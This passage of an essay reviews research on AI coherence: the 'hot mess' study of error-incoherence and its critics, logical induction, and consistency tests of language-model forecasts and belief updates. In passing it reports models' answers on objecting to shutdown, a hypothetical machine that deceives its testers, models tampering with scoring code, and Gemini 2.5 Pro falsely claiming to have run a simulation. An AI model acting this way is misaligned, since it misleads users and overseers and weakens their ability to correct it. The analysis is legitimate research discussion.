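The group mainly tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, which comes in several sizes. All are reasoning models and were current in the summer of 2025, when the group did its research through a fellowship programme at Anthropic. To check the effect of size, the group also tested Google's Gemma3 and Meta's Llama3. These models don't produce a separate block of reasoning, so the group had to tell them to work step by step.

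The models answered two sets of multiple-choice questions. GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions meant to be hard to answer by searching the web, while MMLU covers a wide range of school, university and professional subjects. The researchers collected 30 answers to each question, three with each of ten different sets of worked examples placed before it. They found that their estimates stabilized at about 30 samples.

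For programming, the researchers used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, and had every model attempt each problem 30 times. A model had an hour per attempt and could exchange up to 250 messages with the computer. The researchers scored each attempt by which individual software tests it passed, so a model that failed different tests on different attempts had high variance.

A fourth set of questions concerned safety, such as whether the model would object if someone wanted to disconnect it or change its goals. The researchers asked each of these 30 times too. On one question about disconnection, Claude Sonnet 4 switched between the two possible answers in almost every attempt, though they picked this question because its answers were among the most variable.

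Finally, they trained small networks from scratch to imitate an optimiser, a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. The networks had between 47,000 and 5 million parameters (adjustable numbers), which is tiny by the standards of language models. Each network trained on many examples of good steps, then took 2,048 steps of its own from each of 4,096 starting points. The networks always output their most likely next digit, so the same starting point always led to the same result. The variance therefore came from differences between starting points, not from repeated attempts at one problem.

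### What they found

The clearest result was that error-incoherence rose as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This held on every kind of task and for all the frontier models (the most capable ones). In the optimiser experiment, error-incoherence rose with the number of steps.

This might only be because models reason for longer about harder questions. To check, Hägele and colleagues divided each model's attempts at the same question into those longer and shorter than the median. Longer attempts were about as accurate as shorter ones, but their error-incoherence was much higher. They saw the same pattern on SWE-bench when they compared attempts with more and fewer actions.

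The effect of model size was less clear. Larger models made smaller errors overall, and both bias and variance fell, but not always at the same rate. The researchers grouped the MMLU questions by how long one of the larger Qwen3 models reasoned about them. On questions that needed little reasoning, variance fell faster than bias as the models grew, so the remaining errors became more consistent. On questions that needed the most, variance fell more slowly than bias, and error-incoherence rose.

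Suppose, for example, that a larger model reduces bias² from 0.10 to 0.02 and variance from 0.10 to 0.05. Its total error falls from 0.20 to 0.07, but its error-incoherence rises from 0.50 to about 0.71, even though its answers vary less.

The same pattern appeared with Qwen3 on GPQA, and Gemma3 showed a similar upward tendency on the hardest questions. Llama3 was an exception on MMLU. These trends were noisy, and how long a model reasoned predicted its error-incoherence better than its size did.

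In the optimiser experiment, bias fell much faster than variance as the networks grew. The researchers concluded that the networks learned what to aim for faster than they learned to carry out long sequences of steps reliably. A small network followed the right path for a while and then stalled, which limited how much its results could vary.

Two things reduced error-incoherence in these tests. One was a larger reasoning budget, a setting that lets a model think for longer. This improved accuracy and slightly lowered error-incoherence for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. A larger budget may give a model more chance to go back and correct itself, which could explain why it helped even though error-incoherence rose when a model happened to reason for longer than usual. The reduction was much smaller than that rise.

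The other was ensembling, which means combining several attempts. The researchers took 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in proportion to group size, while bias stayed the same. Averaging ten attempts by the erratic model in the example reduces its variance from 0.18 to 0.018 and its error-incoherence from 0.9 to about 0.47. Averaging does nothing for the consistent model, which gives the same wrong answer every time. It is also hard to use when a model acts in the world, because an action such as deleting a database can't be repeated and averaged.

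### Objections to the measure

A reader who shared RobertM's doubts about the word "incoherence" recalled McDermott's 1976 warning about technical terms borrowed from ordinary words. The researchers chose a ratio to separate the kind of error from its frequency. That is reasonable to study, but a high ratio is not evidence of incoherent reasoning. The erratic model's reasoning would not become less coherent because its error rate fell from 40 per cent to 1 per cent.

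The finding about length could have come out differently. One commenter thought it was trivial, because harder tasks cause more mistakes and mistakes are variance. But mistakes can also be consistent, as when a pupil who misunderstands long division gets the same wrong answer every time. In the erratic model's case, more mistakes would even lower the score.

Its cause is harder to establish. *Another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the questions could be the cause. For many questions, a short chain of reasoning can make only one or two of the four answers look plausible, but a longer chain could lead to any of them. Long attempts would then give more varied answers whichever model produced them. Comparing long and short attempts at the same question doesn't rule this out. The criticism is a good one, and the researchers said they had not investigated the mechanism.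 The criticism weakens their prediction less, because most long tasks outside the laboratory also offer many plausible ways to go wrong.

Another critic suggested in *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* that the models could also have varied for three reasons. A model may lose track of an instruction from much earlier. It may never look for information that would have warned it, even when one question to the user would have been enough. Or it may understand the situation but choose badly because training left it with poorly adjusted values. The critic proposed repeating the failed attempts, first with a reminder of the instruction just before the crucial decision, and then with an explicit chance to ask for more information. Failures that persisted after both changes would probably come from the model's values. The critic expected lost instructions to explain most of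 the rise in variation with length, but had no data.

RobertM objected that the abstract emphasised the wrong results about scale. It mentioned several settings in which larger models were more incoherent, but in most of the experiments error-incoherence stayed level or fell with size. On MMLU, for example, Gemma3's error-incoherence fell with size in four of the five groups of questions and rose slightly in the hardest group. A co-author of the study replied that two out of three kinds of evidence showed a robust positive relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence. But those two were the 2023 survey and the experiment with tiny optimisers. The third, the evidence from actual language models, was mixed.

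The optimiser experiment has a further weakness. When a small network stalls halfway down the bowl, its average finishing point is wrong, which counts as bias, but it stalls because it can't continue, not because it is aiming elsewhere. RobertM therefore denied that falling bias shows a network learning the right goal. A participant who defended the study thought it was at least some evidence of this, but wasn't sure how good a test it was. RobertM seems right about the small networks, since the measurement can't distinguish a wrong aim from an inability to reach the right one.

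### From exam questions to superintelligence

RobertM also objected that tests on small models and multiple-choice questions provide very little evidence about superintelligence. The author who replied disagreed. Progress in AI has depended on scaling laws, regular relationships between a model's size and its performance, which have often held from toy systems to large ones. He expected measurements of different kinds of error to predict the failures of a superintelligence better than thought experiments would. But scaling laws are useful because they are regular, and the relationship between size and error-incoherence changed from one experiment to the next, so there is no single trend to extend.

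The same author explained why he would still prefer a model whose rare failures varied. If it pursued a goal that nobody had trained it to pursue, the goal would probably differ between copies and change over time, so thousands of copies would be less likely to work together towards it. This is the study's strongest connection with the wider dispute, because it concerns whether goals persist. But the researchers compared only the results of separate attempts. If a model fails at a programming problem ten times and breaks a different test each time, its error-incoherence is the same whether it worked without a clear plan in every attempt or consistently followed a different mistaken plan in each one.

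Another participant defended the study more fully. Some people who fear superintelligence expect training to make a machine very good at achieving goals in general before it fully settles which goals the machine has. Such a machine would usually know and take the best route to its wrong goal, so its failures would look alike. A machine that picked a new goal at random each time it started would fail in varied ways, but it might also lose its goal from one day to the next, and would then get very little done. The participant thought that varied failures were clearly some evidence against the feared kind of machine, but extremely weak evidence about much more capable AI.

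The argument is weakest for a machine that deceives its testers. According to the study's author, such a machine would have a high bias, because it would consistently bring about something people didn't want. RobertM answered that it would behave well during testing. Its few errors could be honest mistakes without a pattern, so it would score as incoherent and friendly until it acted. The author is right about how the measure would classify the harmful behaviour once it happened, but by then it would be too late to be much use as a warning.

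Another problem is that varied behaviour in a more capable machine would not by itself be a sign of confusion, because good strategies sometimes require variation. The best way to play rock-paper-scissors against a skilled opponent is to choose at random, and a novelist who asks a model for ten plots wants ten different ones. This problem doesn't affect the study's measurements, because its tasks had definite right answers.

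Hägele and colleagues also gave a theoretical reason to expect incoherence. They described a language model as a dynamical system, meaning that each state leads to the next according to some rule. Hardly any possible dynamical systems optimise a fixed goal, so they argued that developers should not expect to get one that does without considerable effort. RobertM replied by quoting a passage generated by Claude Opus 4.5, which noted that hardly any dynamical systems write grammatical English either. Developers don't pick systems at random, and they are making a considerable effort to build ones that can solve hard problems over long periods. The study's author accepted the point about grammar and said it was the point he had been making, since developers have to work for every property they want. The argument is therefore weak as a forecast, because it applies equally to things that training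 already achieves.

He also said that companies work to reduce errors in general, without trying to change how much of the error is consistent. He was asking what models' remaining failures would look like, not whether models would become better at reaching their targets. This fairly describes what the study measured.

Hägele and colleagues acknowledged a limit of their study that matters more in practice. Some bias comes from a model failing to do what its training rewarded, and some comes from developers rewarding the wrong thing. The researchers believed that their tasks involved little of the second kind. If a developer rewards the wrong thing, a more capable model will get better at doing it. Variance and the first kind of bias will shrink, and the remaining errors will be consistent. Models that tamper with the code that scores their work may be an early example. So even on the researchers'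 account, greater capability could lead a model to pursue a bad goal steadily if developers had trained it to do so.

### How the authors revised their claims

The researchers accepted part of the criticism in the discussion under RobertM's post. One conceded that the word "coherence" had misled people. Another then apologised for the accompanying blog post, which the group had written much more hastily than the paper. He acknowledged that more people would probably read the post and that the group should have put more effort into it than into the paper. He still thought RobertM was wrong about the paper.

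The revisions mostly clarify that the incoherence is in the models' errors. The abstract in the conference listing describes models as becoming more incoherent the longer they reason. The revised paper instead describes their failures as becoming more incoherent, and it replaces "incoherence" with "error-incoherence" in most places. The blog post originally announced that "Scale doesn't imply supercoherence". It now claims only that larger models' errors will not necessarily be more coherent. A new paragraph in the post explains that the method needs a well-defined correct answer and so can reveal little about open-ended or hidden goals.

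The authors kept their main conclusion. They still describe a future in which AI sometimes causes industrial accidents but is less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. Their example is a model that is trying to run a nuclear power plant, gets distracted by French poetry and lets the reactor melt down. Their results give some support to the idea that failures on long tasks will be hard to predict. The example goes beyond those results, because it describes what happens within a single attempt and they measured only how attempts differ from each other.

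## What standard of coherence a finite machine can meet

Even Yudkowsky, who expects a powerful machine to look coherent to people, doesn't expect it to be perfectly coherent. Cyc's builders gave up consistency across their whole system because it took too much effort. A faster computer would have helped, but no finite machine can have perfectly coherent beliefs about everything. Optimists and pessimists therefore need a weaker standard before arguing about whether a machine will meet it.

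### Knowing every digit of pi

Someone who hasn't looked up the 87,653rd digit of pi would sensibly put the probability that it is a 7 at about 10 per cent, because there are ten possible digits and no obvious reason to favour one. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses this example to show that probability theory forbids the sensible answer. It requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. The digits of pi follow from mathematics alone, so if this one is a 7, every statement implies that it is, including "1 + 1 = 2". A coherent reasoner must then be as sure that the digit is a 7 as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. If the digit is not a 7, the reasoner must be just as sure of that.

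Probability theory requires logical omniscience, which means knowing every logical consequence of what one believes. Someone who hasn't seen how a coin landed can be uncertain and still coherent, because thinking can't reveal the result. But thinking can reveal a digit of pi, so under the theory it is incoherent to be uncertain about that digit, even for someone who hasn't yet worked it out.

The same problem affects practical decisions. MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* describes an agent choosing between two methods of sorting data. It knows which method is usually faster, but not which is faster for this data. It could run both to find out, but then it would have sorted the data twice and no longer need to choose. The assistant that moves billing records faces this problem whenever it has to judge whether a change will work before trying it.

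One remedy is to let a reasoner ignore an implication until it has proved it. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed several versions of this since the 1960s, but it doesn't settle what probability the reasoner should assign before then. A reasoner could be 99 per cent sure that the digit was a 7, for no reason, until it worked out the answer.

### The cost of checking

A machine might aim lower and try only to avoid contradictions among the beliefs it has. Two opposite beliefs about the Nile are easy to spot, but a contradiction can also involve fifty beliefs, any forty-nine of which are compatible. The most direct way to check is to try every combination of true and false until one fits all the beliefs. With 300 yes-or-no questions there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. A computer that had tried a billion billion of them every second since the Big Bang would have tried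 only about 4 × 10³⁵. Doubling its speed would let it handle only one more question in the same time.

Real programs can rule out huge numbers of combinations at once, and can often deal with many thousands of yes-or-no questions. But nobody knows a method that is fast in every case, and most computer scientists think there isn't one.

According to Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system of axioms that is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Even with unlimited time, then, a machine that believed only what it could prove from such axioms could never establish that its beliefs were consistent, though they might be consistent. The philosopher J. R. Lucas and later the physicist Roger Penrose concluded that human minds are not machines, because a person can see that a certain statement about such a system is true even though the system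 cannot prove it. The standard reply is that the person can see only that the statement is true *if* the system is consistent, that the system can prove this conditional too, and that people have no special way of knowing whether a complicated system, or their own mind, is consistent.

### Some inferences, some contradictions

Cherniak (1981), in *Minimal Rationality*, asked how rational a creature has to be before it makes sense to say it has beliefs. In his opening example, Sherlock Holmes finds a hidden photograph by having Watson throw a smoke bomb and shout "fire", then watching the photograph's owner run to the hiding place. The trick works because Holmes can predict what she will do from what she believes and wants. He couldn't do that if she never drew conclusions from her beliefs. He also couldn't do it with a theory that applied only to people who draw every conclusion that follows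 from their beliefs, because there are no such people.

Cherniak therefore proposed two conditions between these extremes:

- The agent makes some, but not necessarily all, of the sound inferences that appear useful given what it believes and wants.
- If contradictions arise among its beliefs, it removes some, but not necessarily all, of them.

He added that the agent must not do too many things that make no sense given its beliefs, because otherwise something behaving at random could qualify by luck.

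Cherniak thinks a finite creature would be irrational even to try to do everything that perfect rationality demands. Suppose a woman lives below a dam and believes that the dam will break if it rains, and that it is raining. She needs to conclude that she should leave. If she instead spends the afternoon drawing useless conclusions, such as "it is raining and it is raining," she will drown even though each one follows logically from her beliefs.

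This standard allows people to accept the axioms of arithmetic without knowing whether Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes) follows from them. It also allows them to hold contradictory beliefs that they never think about at the same time. Cherniak considered it worse to miss an easy inference when both premises are in mind than when they are in separate parts of memory. The assistant could meet this standard despite contradicting itself about rivers, since an hour passed between its answers and it drew many useful conclusions about the billing records.

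The weakness of this standard is the word "some", which leaves the minimum unspecified. The philosopher Daniel Dennett had already asked how anyone would choose a minimum below perfection. Cherniak answered that psychology would help by showing which inferences people find easy and how their memory works. That answer is reasonable for people but doesn't carry over to machines. Cherniak himself pointed out in *Feasible Inferences* that very little of what makes an inference feasible for a typical human can be shown in advance to apply to every agent. A machine might find a long proof easy and a child's puzzle hard, so it is unclear which of its failures should count heavily against it.

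Cherniak also described a stricter standard, pragmatic rationality, which requires an agent to make *all* the inferences that are feasible for it and apparently useful. He meant this as an account of how an agent ought to reason, rather than a condition for having beliefs, since people who sometimes forget the obvious still have beliefs. It is closer to what most people would want from an AGI, but it too depends on knowing which inferences are feasible.

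### How much a bookmaker can win

Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane, of Carnegie Mellon University, proposed measuring how incoherent an agent is instead of setting a standard that it either meets or fails. A bookmaker's guaranteed profit from a Dutch book depends on the size of the bets, so they divided the profit by the amount at stake.

The agent that gave 0.6 to both rain and no rain was certain to lose 20 cents on its two tickets. Considered separately, each ticket could have lost it the full price of 60 cents, which makes $1.20 at stake:

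0.20 / 1.20 ≈ 0.17.

If it had given 0.51 to each, it would have been certain to lose 2 cents out of $1.02, for a score of about 0.02.

Another measure divides the agent's sure loss by what the bookmaker risks. He sells each ticket for 60 cents and might have to pay $1, so he risks 40 cents on each. The first agent's score becomes 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25. The choice of measure can affect which of two agents looks more incoherent. Suppose another agent gives each horse in a three-horse race a 0.4 probability of winning. It also pays $1.20 for tickets that are certain to return $1, so the first measure gives it the same score as the first agent. But the bookmaker now risks 60 cents on each of three tickets, so the agent's score by the second measure is only 0.20 / 1.80, or about 0.11.

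A scale like this is useful because it distinguishes minor lapses in coherence from severe ones. Philosophers have used similar measures to argue that becoming less incoherent benefits even an agent that can't be fully coherent.

This measure works badly when the agent's only fault is not having done a calculation. Suppose a reasoner gives a 10 per cent probability to a particular digit of pi being a 7, and a bookmaker has worked the digit out. If it is a 7, he pays the reasoner 10 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the digit is a 7, and the reasoner loses the 90 cents it had at stake. If it isn't, he sells the reasoner the same ticket for 10 cents, and the ticket pays nothing. In both cases the reasoner was certain to lose its whole stake, so its sensible answer of 10 per cent gets the worst possible score.

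### Noticing patterns before proving them

Another approach requires coherence only eventually. A program can keep revising its probabilities for ever so that they approach coherent values. But Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues observed in *Uniform Coherence* (2016) that this doesn't restrict the program's probabilities at any particular time. The program could give a claim any probability until it proved or refuted the claim.

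They wanted a reasoner to notice logical patterns sooner. Suppose a computation will output 0, output 1 or run for ever, and takes too long to run. A good reasoner shouldn't think that each of the two outputs has a probability of 90 per cent, since they can't both happen. Their standard, which MIRI says they later renamed inductive coherence, concerns lists of statements that a program can write out quickly. "Quickly" means that the time needed to reach the nth statement grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. There are three conditions:

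- The probability of an outright contradiction approaches zero.
- If each statement on a list provably implies the next, the probability that the reasoner gives to the nth statement at stage n settles towards a fixed value.
- If there are three lists, and it is provable for every n that exactly one of the three nth statements is true, the probabilities the reasoner gives them at stage n get closer and closer to adding up to 1.

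The proofs can be far too long for anyone to find by stage n. The reasoner must still recognise the pattern not much later than a fast program could list the statements.

Inductive coherence covers logical relations but not frequencies. It requires that the probabilities of the ten possible values for a distant digit of pi eventually add up to about 1, but not that each be about 10 per cent. MIRI had a separate method for learning frequencies, and at first the two seemed very hard to combine.

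### A market in mathematical statements

Logical induction, which Garrabrant and his co-workers published later in 2016, combines them. It treats the reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market:

1. Each day, the reasoner sets prices for tickets on mathematical statements. A ticket pays $1 if its statement is true, so a price of 10 cents means a probability of 10 per cent. The reasoner has to buy or sell at these prices.
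2. A slow but reliable process publishes theorems. By day n, for example, it might have published everything that has a proof of n characters or fewer.
3. Traders look at the prices so far and place orders. Each trader is a program, and the time it takes on day n can't grow faster than a fixed power of n.
4. A trader exploits the reasoner if its possible losses are limited and its possible gains are not. To work these out, one values its tickets in every way that fits the theorems published so far.
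5. If no such trader can exploit the reasoner, the reasoner is a logical inductor.

Suppose a new statement appears each day, saying that some digit of pi is a 7. The digits are so far along that nobody can calculate them until long afterward. If the reasoner prices every ticket at 30 cents, a trader can sell it one for 30 cents and pay out $1 about one time in ten, for an average profit of 20 cents. The trader can't sell a ticket every day, because the digits not yet calculated might all be 7s, and then there would be no limit to what it could lose. But it can stake a small part of its money, wait for the calculations, and then sell more. By repeating this, it can make its money grow without limit.

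A logical inductor can't let this happen, so its prices can't stay at 30 cents. They can't stay at 5 cents either, because a trader could then buy tickets and make 5 cents each on average, so they have to approach 10 cents. This assumes that fast programs can't predict the digits. If there were a quick rule for picking out the 7s, a trader would use it and the prices would have to reflect it. Once the process publishes a digit, the price of its ticket moves towards $0 or $1. The standard therefore allows the sensible answer of 10% until the reasoner can calculate the digit, although strict probability theory forbids it.

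The same pressure makes the prices consistent with each other. If tickets for the ten possible values of a digit cost $1.10 in total, a trader can sell one of each and later pay out only $1. Garrabrant and colleagues also describe groups of seven statements in which exactly three are true but it is hard to tell which. A logical inductor learns to give each group probabilities that add up to about 3, even if it can't tell which three are true. In the limit, its beliefs are fully coherent. The researchers listed seventeen properties that people had wanted from such a reasoner. They designed their algorithm to have only two of them, that a computer can run it and that traders can't exploit it in practice, and then proved that it has ten of the others.

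"Logical Induction" compares the reasoner to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who received formulas from Srinivasa Ramanujan, often without proofs. After checking enough of them, Hardy could reasonably trust Ramanujan's later claims before anyone had proved them. A logical inductor can similarly come to trust its own axioms. If the axioms are consistent, it becomes nearly certain that no proof up to a given length contains a contradiction, even if that length grows extremely fast from day to day. But it never becomes certain that no proof of any length contains one. It therefore gets much of the assurance people want about consistency without proving what Gödel showed to be unprovable.

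The reasoner can find stable prices even for statements about its own prices. Suppose a statement is true if its price today is below 50 cents, and false otherwise. Traders will buy at 40 cents, because the statement is then true, and sell at 60 cents, because it is then false. If they could switch instantly from buying to selling at exactly 50 cents, no price would be stable. But the rules require their orders to change gradually as the price changes, so there is always a price at which they stop trading. For statements like this, the price approaches 50 cents. The algorithm sets all its other prices the same way, by combining more and more traders into one large trader and looking for prices at which that trader wouldn't buy or sell.

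### Guarantees without a deadline

These guarantees hold only in the limit. Under the theorem about pi, the price will always be within a cent of 10 cents after some day, but there is no limit on how late that day might be. Garrabrant and his co-workers show that a logical inductor is still a logical inductor if someone sets all its prices to zero on the 23rd day, or ruins them on any finite number of days. So no record of a machine's outputs so far could establish whether it meets the standard.

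The algorithm is also far too slow to use, and the group call it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It uses computing time inefficiently and has no method for choosing which questions are worth thinking about, whereas Cherniak's minimally rational woman knows that she should think about the dam.

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of the theory, calls it a partial solution and notes that the particular time limit on traders isn't crucial. With a stricter limit, the traders would find fewer patterns, so the reasoner could run faster but would overlook more. This may be the theory's most useful idea for judging real machines, because it makes coherence depend on how hard someone can look for mistakes.

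### Does incoherence cost anything?

Each standard so far treats coherence as the aim and allows for some failure to reach it. In *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, the psychologists Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig deny that coherence is a universal test of rationality. They would rather judge beliefs and choices by how well they work in the world, for example by the accuracy of a person's judgements or by the person's health.

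They point out that coherent beliefs can be disastrously wrong. Someone who gives 99 per cent to HIV not causing AIDS and 1 per cent to its causing AIDS is coherent. By one estimate they cite, a similar belief in the South African government under Thabo Mbeki led to about 330,000 deaths, because the government did not provide timely treatment. Someone who gives 99.9 per cent to HIV causing AIDS and 1 per cent to its not causing AIDS is incoherent, because the two add up to 100.9 per cent. But that person would have supported treatment.

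Arkes and colleagues also looked for evidence that incoherence harms people. Among 107 articles on money pumps, they found no demonstration of anyone being exploited repeatedly because of circular preferences. They also searched for studies of preference reversals, in which people choose one of two lotteries but put a higher price on the other. Of 1,036 articles, only four tested whether people lost money as a result. In one of these, people reversed their preferences a third of the time at first, but less than 5 per cent of the time after nine rounds in which the experimenters exploited them. In another, the number of reversals in one group fell from 55 to 1 after three trades that exploited them.

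The failure to find a human money pump is weak evidence that incoherence is harmless, because few of these researchers had tried to exploit anyone. The four experiments are more informative, but they partly support the other side. People became more consistent when inconsistency cost them money, as we would expect from Omohundro's argument about markets.

Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer (2016) studied decisions about the PSA test, which doctors use to screen for prostate cancer. They found no evidence that men were worse off for having beliefs that broke the rules of probability, and suggested that consistency may matter relatively little in settings that reward accuracy. But the men's beliefs about the test's advantages and disadvantages didn't explain whether they said they had taken it. Inconsistent beliefs can hardly do much damage if people don't act on them, so the finding is a poor guide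 to how inconsistency would affect a machine that does act on its probabilities.

Arkes and his co-authors do not say that coherence is always unimportant. They accept that it can help people reach other goals, such as fairness. It can also make beliefs more accurate. Suppose one scores probabilities by squared error, so that lower is better. If it rains, the agent that gave 0.6 to rain and 0.6 to no rain scores

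(1 − 0.6)² + (0 − 0.6)² = 0.52,

and it gets the same score if it doesn't rain. An agent that gave 0.5 to each would score 0.50 either way. On this measure, for any incoherent set of probabilities there is a coherent set that does better whatever happens. The gain here is tiny, though, and looking out of the window would help far more.

### What each standard would require of an AGI

| Standard | What an AGI would have to do | The difficulty in applying it |
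|---|---|---|
| Perfect belief coherence | Know every logical consequence of its beliefs | No finite machine can do it |
| Minimal rationality | Draw some of the useful conclusions and remove some of the contradictions | Nobody knows how many are enough, or which should be easy for a machine |
| A low degree of incoherence | Keep any guaranteed loss small compared with the stakes | It penalises honest uncertainty about unfinished calculations |
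| Inductive coherence | Learn logical patterns before it can prove them | No finite test can show whether it will |
| Logical induction | Also learn frequencies, and leave no error that a fast program could exploit for ever | No finite test can show whether it will, and the known algorithm is too slow |
| Success in the world | Hold accurate beliefs that serve its goals, and be coherent where that helps | Someone has to know the right answers or wait for the results |

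Minimal rationality is too low a standard for an AGI with important work to do. Cherniak designed it to decide who has beliefs, and having beliefs doesn't qualify someone to run a power station. His stricter standard is more suitable. An AGI that met it would look for contradictions where they could do harm and ignore most of the rest. If it ran a power station, it should not hold contradictory beliefs about whether a valve is open, though it might never notice a contradiction in its beliefs about the length of the Nile.

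Logical induction suggests making a standard of coherence more definite by specifying who is looking for mistakes and how much time they have. An AGI might pass when human experts have a month to find a contradiction that matters, but fail when another AGI has an hour. An optimist thinking of the experts and a pessimist thinking of the other AGI could then disagree about whether the machine is coherent while expecting the same behaviour from it.

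## Whether present models hold consistent beliefs and preferences

Anyone can ask a language model related questions and check whether its answers are consistent, though no finite test can show that the model is a logical inductor. Researchers test beliefs by asking for probabilities, and preferences by asking the model to make many choices and looking for a ranking that would explain them.

### Probabilities that a trader could exploit

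Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.5 that a hurricane will hit Florida next August, 0.4 that one will hit Texas, and 0.3 that one will hit Florida or Texas. These probabilities can't all be right. If a hurricane hits Florida, one has hit Florida or Texas, so the last probability must be at least 0.5. It also can't be more than 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9.

A trader could profit from the mistake. Suppose each ticket pays $1 if a hurricane hits a state it names. The trader buys a "Florida or Texas" ticket from the model for 30 cents and sells it a "Florida" ticket for 50 cents, which leaves him 20 cents ahead. If a hurricane hits Florida, he collects $1 and pays out $1. If one hits only Texas, he collects $1 and pays out nothing. If neither state is hit, neither ticket pays. He therefore makes at least 20 cents in every case.

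Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, measured inconsistency by the profit that such a trader could guarantee. They collected questions about events in mid-2024 from forecasting websites and news articles, generated logically related questions, and asked the model each one separately. Their ten checks included whether the probabilities of an event and its opposite added up to one, and whether the answer stayed the same when a question was reworded.

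Their trader faces prices that move as he buys, so his profits are smaller than in the hurricane example. Giving 0.5 to an event and 0.6 to its opposite allows a profit of about one cent, and they counted a profit of that size or larger as a failure. On the same scale, the probabilities for "Florida" and "Florida or Texas" would allow a profit of about four cents.

On questions from forecasting websites, OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, failed 58 per cent of the checks on opposites and 56 per cent of the checks on rewording. The word "not" was probably not the main difficulty, because a model that misunderstood negation should do much worse on opposites than on rewordings. Unsteady probabilities would make a model do badly on both. o1-mini failed only 27 per cent of the checks in which one event guaranteed another, but those are easier to pass, because two probabilities that are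 far apart can both vary a little and still be in the right order.

Models that were more consistent also tended to forecast more accurately. The check on conditional probabilities predicted accuracy best. It requires the probability of A, multiplied by the probability of B if A happens, to equal the probability of both. On the website questions, failures on this check had a correlation of 0.92 with forecasting error. But some checks predicted accuracy poorly, and on the news questions the models that were more consistent on opposites were, if anything, slightly worse forecasters.

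Paleka and colleagues also tried to make GPT-4o mini more consistent by asking it related questions and adjusting its answers to fit together. The adjusted answers did better on the consistency checks used to adjust them, but not reliably better on other checks or in accuracy. A forecaster can pass several of the checks by answering "50 per cent" to every question.

More capable models tend to forecast more accurately, so the link between consistency and accuracy suggests that consistency also improves with capability. But the study compared only a few models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview, all from 2024 and now much less capable than the best models.

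### One conversation or several

In a smaller test, *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) looked for Dutch books in the forecasts of Gemma 4 31B (a 2026 model), Gemini 2.5 Pro and the older Qwen 2.5 32B, using ten scenarios for each of three rules of probability. When they asked the related questions in separate conversations, nearly every model broke nearly every rule more than half the time. When they asked them all in one conversation, Gemini's failure rate fell to 10 per cent, and Gemma failed in one scenario out of 30.

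The assistant that contradicted itself about the Nile could have the same problem. Within one conversation, a model can read its earlier answers and choose a number that fits them. Filbry and colleagues concluded that the models can apply the elementary rules of probability but keep no shared record between conversations. That seems right, but consistency within a conversation is then a modest achievement, because if the first probability is a bad guess, the model will choose later ones to fit it.

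An optimist could propose giving the model a record of everything it has said. Checking new statements against that record would be difficult for a model with millions of users, but the model could still keep a record of the beliefs that matter for a particular job.

The newer models were more consistent than the older one within a conversation, but they were still very inconsistent across conversations. Gemma 4 31B is fairly small and Gemini 2.5 Pro dates from 2025, so neither is close to the most capable current models.

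### Learning from evidence

A coherent reasoner also has to change its probabilities by the right amount when it learns something. Bayes' rule gives that amount. Suppose a protein is equally likely to belong to class X or class Y, and a test is positive for 80 per cent of X proteins and 20 per cent of Y proteins. After a positive result, the probability of X is

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.

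A second, independent positive result raises it to

(0.8 × 0.8) / (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) ≈ 0.94.

Filbry and colleagues gave models a harder version of this problem, with eight classes of protein and six possible tests. They invented the names and probabilities so that no model could have learned the answers in training. Each model received all the relevant probabilities, chose a test, saw the result and updated. They compared each model with an ideal reasoner that followed Bayes' rule exactly.

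When five models, including Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 35B (both from 2026), had to answer without reasoning first, all five soon departed from Bayes' rule. By the end, they gave the correct class a probability averaging more than 30 percentage points below the ideal reasoner's. Three of the models could also reason before answering. When they did, their answers were almost exact, and Gemma 4 31B matched the ideal reasoner.

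The researchers also used the game of twenty questions, in which a model tries to identify an animal. They had no outside standard for the probabilities, so they worked out what the model should believe from its own judgements of how well each answer fitted each animal. This makes the game a purer test of coherence. Reasoning helped again, and Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

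In the hardest protein problems, the probabilities had no exact formula, and the only practical method was to run a simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro had no means of running one, so it made up the results and carried on. This was a failure of inferential coherence, because the model had correctly worked out that it needed a simulation and then falsely reported running one. When the researchers let it run code, it wrote a proper simulation and matched the ideal reasoner.

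An earlier study, *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025), found that larger and more capable models updated their beliefs more consistently with the theorem. It tested models that had been trained to predict text but not yet trained as assistants. In the newer experiments, reasoning before answering made more difference than a model's age, since even the models from 2026 did badly without it.

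### Defining a concept and misusing it

A model might explain that a haiku has lines of five, seven and five syllables, and then write one with eight syllables in the middle. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models for failures like this on 32 concepts. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. The researchers then asked them to classify, produce and edit examples, and counted how often a model got these wrong after giving a correct definition. Failure rates were high for every model and in every subject area, and differed only slightly between models.

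These failures are surprising because a person who can define a concept correctly usually understands it. They aren't always contradictions, since the model with the faulty haiku may have correct beliefs about haiku and be bad at counting syllables. But if it also calls its poem a haiku, its statements conflict. The models performed similarly, so there is little sign that the problem shrinks with capability. But these models, which included GPT-4o, are too old to show how today's best systems would do.

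### Fitting a ranking to a model's choices

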